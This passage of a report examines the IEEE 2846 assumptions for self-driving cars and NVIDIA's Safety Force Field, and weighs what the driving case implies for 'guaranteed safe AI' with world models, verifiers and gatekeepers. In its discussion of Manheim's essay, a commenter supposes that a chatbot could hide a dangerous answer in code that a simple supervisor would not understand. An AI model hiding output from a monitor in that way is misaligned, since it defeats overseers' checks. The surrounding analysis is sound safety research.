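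### Where the numbers come from

Regulators have specified only a few of the assumptions a car may make about other road users. IEEE's 2022 overview quotes a German rule under which a self-driving car may assume that vehicles ahead brake at no more than 10 m/s². The only other precedent the IEEE group found was a United Nations rule for automated lane-keeping, but it covers the car's own braking, treating anything above 5 m/s² by the system as an emergency manoeuvre. An EU regulation followed in August 2022. It sets a pedestrian speed of 5 km/h (about 1.4 m/s) for collision-avoidance tests, though Graubohm and colleagues point out that even young children can run twice as fast.

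Developers can also try to measure the limits. Certad, Tschernuth and Olaverri-Monreal (2023), in *Extraction of Road Users' Behavior From Realistic Data*, applied the standard's method to almost three hours of drone footage of a university campus in Aachen, Germany. The footage shows 1,124 vehicles and 7,101 pedestrians, cyclists and other vulnerable road users. Their software treated each car in turn as the ego vehicle, found the situations it was in, and recorded the most extreme movement of everyone around it.

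In 328 cases of one vehicle following another, the hardest braking by the leader was about 2.0 m/s², a fifth of the German figure. Suppose two cars are travelling at 50 km/h, and the follower responds in 0.5 seconds and brakes at 6.7 m/s². Lowering the leader's assumed maximum braking from 10 m/s² to 2.0 m/s² reduces the gap the follower needs from 11.7 m to about 0.4 m.

Nobody should drive 0.4 m behind another car, because the gap has to leave room for an emergency stop. The footage evidently contains no emergency stops. Certad and colleagues warn that their figure for pedestrians walking ahead of a car, which rests on three cases, may not be representative. The same doubt applies to any maximum taken from a short recording, because the events that matter most are the least likely to appear in it.

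IEEE (2025) has since issued a companion guide, IEEE 3321-2024, on choosing and checking the values. It covers how to identify relevant situations and road users, how to update the assumptions as a situation develops, and how to test the chosen values by examining how the safety model behaves with them. The guide is a recommended practice, so it advises developers on method but lets them choose the values.

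The amendment 2846a-2025 adds lane changes, merging lanes and more types of road user to the main standard, along with guidance on building complex situations out of simple ones. IEEE originally expected to finish the amendment in early 2024. In May 2026, IEEE was selling the approved draft and planned to publish the formal version that summer. Its catalogue now lists the amendment as a standard and lists no further projects under way.

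*An Ontology-based Approach Towards Traceable Behavior Specifications in Automated Driving* (2024) notes that the standard also does not settle how the assumptions should depend on the operational design domain or on how the car itself is meant to behave. Both affect the values to be assumed. A vehicle ahead cannot brake at anything like 10 m/s² on ice, and pedestrians outside a school need a different limit from pedestrians beside a motorway.

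### Does agreement make an assumption safe?

The best argument for IEEE 2846 is that it makes assumptions explicit. Graubohm and colleagues could not find out what SFF assumes about hidden pedestrians, and they had the same complaint about RSS. If every company had to list its limits in the same format, a regulator could compare them. After a crash, investigators could ask whether the car had made the right assumption about deceleration, as Weast told Fierce Electronics, and that question is much easier to answer than whether a neural network drove well.

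According to the IEEE working group's web page, *VT/ITS/ADS Behavioral Safety*, the standard does not cover errors of perception and prediction and "does not guarantee the safety of the overall system in all scenarios". A car could assume a sensible running speed for pedestrians and still hit one its sensors had missed.

An agreed number can also be wrong. Under the German rule, an SFF car that brakes at 6.7 m/s² and follows at 25 m/s needs a gap of 15.4 m, plus an allowance for reaction time. That gap is 2.3 m too short behind a car that can brake at 1.1g, so a manufacturer can follow the rule and its car can still hit the one ahead.

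Weast's comparison with speed limits fails here. A speed limit is a rule that drivers can obey, but an assumed running speed is a prediction about pedestrians, who don't know what it is. Regulators can properly decide how much risk is acceptable, but they still need evidence of how often people exceed whatever speed the regulators choose.

Manufacturers can make an agreed assumption about automated cars true by building cars that keep to it. SFF's no-collision theorem depends on cars doing so, since a car must never brake harder than the car behind it assumes. IEEE 2846 doesn't ensure this. *Compatibility and future-proof testing for multi-agent systems* (Li, Fiaschi and colleagues, 2026) points out that the standard neither prescribes how the automated car itself should behave nor guarantees that two conforming vehicles are safe together.

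Testing every car against the same reference vehicle would not be enough either. Li and colleagues illustrate this with points on a plane, where two points are safe together if they are no more than a distance δ apart. Two points on opposite sides of a reference point can each be δ from it, and so 2δ from each other. On the road, one company's car might brake unusually hard while another's follows unusually closely. Each could be safe with an ordinary car, yet the second could run into the back of the first.

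Li and colleagues propose that a regulator publish a set of reference vehicles and that each developer show that its car is safe with every possible car that is safe with that set. Developers could then keep their designs secret from one another. A larger reference set makes safety easier to show, because it rules out more of the unusual cars that a new design would otherwise have to cope with. The regulator would still have to decide how hard a car may brake and how closely it may follow, because its choice of reference vehicles sets those limits.

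## Does the driving case support guaranteed safe AI?

Some AI researchers want every powerful AI system to come with the kind of guarantee that SFF offers for cars. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) set out the idea in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, whose 17 authors include Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. A guaranteed safe AI system, as they define it, depends on three components:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings;
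- a safety specification, which states mathematically which effects are acceptable;
- a verifier, which produces a checkable guarantee that the system meets the specification, provided the world model is right.

The guarantee can be a proof that the system never breaks the specification, or an upper limit on the probability that it will.

Advocates of guaranteed safe AI argue that testing alone cannot guarantee safety. If a car drives a million miles without a test driver having to step in, its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles, but only while conditions stay the same. The figure may no longer apply if human drivers get used to self-driving cars and start to drive more aggressively around them. The Safety Force Field handles that change better because its proof covers any behaviour within the assumed limits, however common it becomes.

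### Applying the scheme to SFF

Dalrymple and colleagues base their driving example on Rulebooks, a model that ranks driving rules by priority, so the comparison with SFF below is this report's interpretation.

SFF's world model consists of its equations of motion and its assumed limits on how road users brake, react and run. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest defining a set of possible human actions and checking the specification against all of them, without predicting which will happen. SFF does this when it allows for another driver braking at any rate between two limits. But they also want the world model to cover everything relevant to safety and to express its own uncertainty. SFF allows for measurement error but assigns no probability to black ice or to a pedestrian running faster than the assumed limit.

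SFF's specification is that claimed sets must not overlap. Dalrymple and colleagues grade specifications from 0 to 7, and this one belongs at level 3, which covers hand-written rules about limited properties that are fairly easy to formalise. They also want society to decide the acceptable level of risk through collective deliberation. NVIDIA's engineers wrote SFF's specification themselves, and the wider group behind IEEE 2846 did not set the numbers.

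Like SFF, guaranteed safe AI places no conditions on how developers build the main system. SFF splits the verifier's job between its proof and its supervisor. A person can read and check the proof, which is what Dalrymple and colleagues ask of their highest grade of verifier. However, the proof covers only the equations, so a bug in the supervisor's code could cause a crash without contradicting the theorem.

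SFF also says nothing about how likely its assumptions are to hold, and that probability can matter more than the proof. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula. If the world model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, a proof that covers n steps holds in the real world with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

Suppose a car checks its surroundings ten times a second, and its world model has a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong at each check. An hour of driving includes 36,000 checks, so the guarantee has at least a 96.5% chance of holding for the hour. Over 100 hours, that lower bound falls to 2.7%. Most errors would not lead to a crash, so the car's chance of avoiding one would be much higher. But to raise the bound to 99.99% over 100 hours, engineers would have to reduce the chance of error to about 1 in 36 billion per check, and a better proof would not help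 them do that.

For this reason, the driving example in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* includes a backup system with a smaller specification and weaker assumptions. Monitors check whether the main world model still fits the conditions and switch to the backup if that model is about to fail. Koopman's defensive regions serve much the same purpose. Both approaches have the drawback that the car must recognise in time that conditions have changed.

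### Manheim's provably safe car

In *Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars*, an essay on the online forum LessWrong, David Manheim (2024) used self-driving cars to answer critics who think proofs are useless for physical machines that operate among people. He admitted that he was adding proof to a largely solved problem, and he did not claim that proofs could make AI safe in general.

The car Manheim describes runs on a small operating-system core that engineers have proved free of faults such as buffer overflows and deadlocks. Nobody can prove that a sensor will work, but engineers can measure how often it fails and add redundancy, as they do with other hardware. RSS defines safe driving, and simple verified code restricts the neural network's commands to those that RSS allows. NVIDIA had proposed this kind of supervisor in 2019.

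Oliver Habryka, who leads the team that runs LessWrong, objected strongly to Manheim's original claim that cars obeying the rules would "only have accidents if their sensors are incorrect". He pointed out that a car with perfect sensors could still crash if it overestimated its grip on a slippery road or its software misread the road layout. He wrote that RSS rules out accidents only in "an extremely simplified toy world", and that getting from there to real roads is the central problem for provably safe AI.

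Manheim changed "have" to "cause" and defended the rest. He argued that a careful driver can still be hit by a reckless one, and that an AI system that could prevent all harm would have to be a "universal dictator" controlling everyone else. In traffic, safety means each driver follows rules that minimise foreseeable dangers. He regarded slippery roads as a problem that ordinary safety engineering already handles.

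The boxed-in car in NVIDIA's introduction supports Manheim on the first point, since no rule for one vehicle can prevent every collision. But "cause" is harder to define than he suggests. Habryka replied that a car could obey RSS and still drive recklessly near pedestrians if it made the wrong assumptions about them. Manheim answered that the RSS paper requires a car to be cautious on residential streets and able to stop without coming within 50 cm of a pedestrian. That protection still depends on the model's assumptions about how pedestrians move. A car that assumes a top speed of 1.8 m/s for pedestrians could hit a running child and not count as the cause of the crash under its own model.

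Another commenter asked who is to blame when a car skids. The answer is easy if a vandal poured oil on the road, but harder if a lorry spilled it by accident. If the road was icy, perhaps the city should have salted it. The commenter also worried that a company might define fault in a way that protects it from liability.

SFF replaces "cause" with a precise test of whether a car's actions raise the safety potential, but the result depends on which potential the engineers choose.

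### "Modulo assumptions"

Thomas Dietterich, a machine-learning researcher, thought Manheim's method worked well for known hazards but not for unknown ones, and concluded that "safety in an open world cannot be proved". A car's perception software has to report how unsure it is, so that the car can slow down when necessary. Dietterich considered this problem solved for situations like those in the training data. In new situations, the software needs an internal representation that separates the unfamiliar from the familiar, and he believed nobody could guarantee that it has one. The car also has to predict the movements of toddlers, kangaroos and people on vehicles invented after its software was trained.

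Manheim agreed with that as a general claim but said it did not affect his narrower one. He compared it to computer security, where programmers can prove that software has no known type of technical flaw even though a fraudster might still talk an employee into revealing a password. Refusing to prove software free of those flaws until somebody has solved the problem of fraud would delay useful work.

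Dietterich then suggested calling the field "provable safety modulo assumptions", where "modulo" is a mathematician's word for "apart from". Researchers would list their assumptions and measure progress by how much they shortened the list. Manheim liked the idea and added the phrase to his title.

By this measure, SFF has made mixed progress. It doesn't have to predict what a driver will do within the assumed braking limits, which removes a large assumption. But it still relies on assumptions about grip, perception and the braking limits themselves, which are the ones Koopman and others found hardest to justify.

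A different commenter thought the supervisor would either restrict the neural network so much that the car could not drive well, or allow actions that nobody could prove were safe. Manheim replied that the checks are fairly simple, because changing lanes requires a formula for distance and in most other situations the supervisor only has to limit the car's speed.

SFF has a safety proof and still lets a car keep up with traffic if engineers assume good grip and slow pedestrians. But a car that allows for ice and running pedestrians has to drive very slowly, so engineers still face the commenter's dilemma when they choose the assumptions.

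### Dickson's critique

Andrew Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, treats driving as evidence against guaranteed safe AI. Self-driving cars rely heavily on machine learning, lives are at stake, and companies have spent a lot of money on them. Dickson argues that if anyone could prove how an AI system would behave in the physical world, cars would be a likely place to see such a proof. Engineers use formal methods to check a car's software and its approximate models of the road, but no car comes with a proof that it will not crash.

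His other example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used a tool called PropCheck to show that the lander's software would not fail because of its own bugs, but they proved nothing about the landing itself. Dickson cites an analysis that attributes about 20% of the risk in Mars missions to software, and says that about half of all such missions have failed. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate from about 50% to 40%.

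He also asks how anyone could know that a proof describes the actual machine. The wiring might differ from the design, or a part might be defective, so he expects any such guarantee to need continual physical inspection. A car has this problem throughout its life, since wear to its tyres and brakes gradually makes it differ from the car described in the proof.

One reader complained that Dickson was attacking a stronger claim than Dalrymple and colleagues had made. Dickson had argued, for instance, that proving a strand of DNA harmless would require simulating the whole human body, whereas Dalrymple and colleagues had proposed DNA-making machines that provably cannot produce certain pathogens. Dickson also says that advocates mostly want proofs that effectively guarantee a failure rate of zero, but under the definition in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a limit on the probability of failure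 is enough.

Steve Omohundro, who co-wrote that paper, replied in the comments on Dickson's essay that engineers can design new systems whose safety is easy to verify, so they do not need to verify every possible system. This works for the parts of traffic that engineers control, such as the brakes of new cars and the layout of streets, but they cannot design how pedestrians behave.

Another commenter distinguished between proving that a program does what its programmer wants and proving that it harms nothing else. The second proof requires a list of all the ways the program could affect the rest of the world. Driving is unusually easy in this respect because SFF has to prevent only one kind of harm, contact between road users, which can be defined geometrically. Its supervisor also checks only steering and acceleration.

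A chatbot's output is much harder to check. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that whether advice is harmful can depend on many facts about the world, and that people disagree about what counts as harm. In the discussion of Manheim's essay, a commenter added that a chatbot might hide a dangerous answer in code, which a simple supervisor would not understand. Manheim suggested that the supervisor could reject anything it couldn't understand. That might work, but it would also block some useful answers, much as a cautious SFF car gives up speed. So the driving case best supports guaranteed safe AI for machines with few controls, where harm is narrowly defined.

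### NVIDIA's 2026 design

NVIDIA now sells a system with the structure that SFF was designed for. *NVIDIA DRIVE AV Software Debuts in All-New Mercedes-Benz CLA*, which accompanied CES in January 2026, describes a neural network, trained end to end, that does the main driving, and a "classical safety stack" that runs alongside it to add redundancy and guardrails. The CLA's system is at level 2 of driving automation, so a human driver has to supervise it.

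The announcement does not mention SFF or claim a mathematical proof, and neither does NVIDIA's March 2025 launch announcement for Halos, the safety system on which the classical stack is built. The stack could still contain SFF or something derived from it.

In the Halos announcement, Marco Pavone, who leads NVIDIA's self-driving research, says end-to-end systems "preclude traditional compositional design and verification". Engineers cannot check such a system part by part and then combine the results, which is a good reason to have a separate supervisor.

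NVIDIA's evidence consists largely of certificates and tests. The CLA has a five-star rating from Euro NCAP, the European crash-testing programme. In October 2026, NVIDIA introduced the Halos SAFE assessment scheme, which combines simulations, road tests and monitoring of cars in use, according to Jiemian News (2026). Potter (2026) reports in *Volvo, Mercedes And VW Turn To Nvidia For European Self-Driving Push* that the scheme gives regulators safety evidence they can trace. Dalrymple and colleagues place standardised tests at level 2 of their scale for verifiers, which runs to 10, and the start of strong guarantees at level 8.

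### When proofs become cheap

Safeguarded AI, the largest public programme built on these ideas, has also moved away from physical machines for now. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is spending £59 million on the programme, which Dalrymple originally directed. The plan was to use AI in safety-critical industries under mathematical guarantees, to persuade governments that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that checks its decisions.

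Nora Ammann (2026), the current director, writes in *Safeguarded AI: Programme Thesis* that international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme has also moved £18 million from training specialised AI models to building tools for modelling and proof. In an interview with ARIA (2025), its leaders said that general AI models would probably soon have many of the skills the programme had planned to train.

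According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the agency cancelled a planned call for projects on physical systems and is now funding eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million. ARIA attributes the change to the speed of AI progress and the urgent need for better cyber defence, so it is not evidence that physical modelling failed. Ammann still lists car control units and robots among possible later applications. The programme ends in late 2027.

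AI has meanwhile made software proofs much easier to produce. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Anthropic's model Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source software libraries in a project with the company Theorem. Such work used to take experts years. The proofs total 180 million lines, according to *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026).

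The proofs show that each of 239 test programs will finish normally, without a crash or memory error, on the specified inputs of less than 64 MB (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points*). Kleppmann (2025) explains in *Prediction* that language models suit this work because a small, trusted program checks every proof and rejects any that is invalid, so the model's mistakes do no harm and it can try again.

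This makes the lower layers of Manheim's car practical. A manufacturer could prove that its supervisor's code implements SFF's equations correctly, which would close the gap between the theorem and the software. It could also produce separate proofs for thousands of Koopman's micro-ODDs, so a car could use a narrow, less cautious set of assumptions more often.

Claude's proofs also depend on a world model, which describes a RISC-V processor running Linux. A model of a processor can be very accurate because manufacturers build processors to match a published specification. Roads have no such specification, and a proof cannot establish whether there is ice around the next bend. The software project's goal was also easier to define, since programmers largely agree on what counts as a crash and the libraries already came with tests.

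Ammann expects that as AI takes over the proofs, trust will rest mainly on the specifications and assumptions, and part of ARIA's programme aims to help people check both. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that language models could write world models as readable programs and look for cases where two proposed specifications conflict. For a car, such a search might reveal that nobody had set a limit for electric scooters.

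However easy it becomes for AI to produce proofs, engineers will still have to measure how fast scooters go and how hard drivers brake in an emergency. The drone footage from Aachen contains no emergency stops, so measuring emergency braking will take many more hours of observation.
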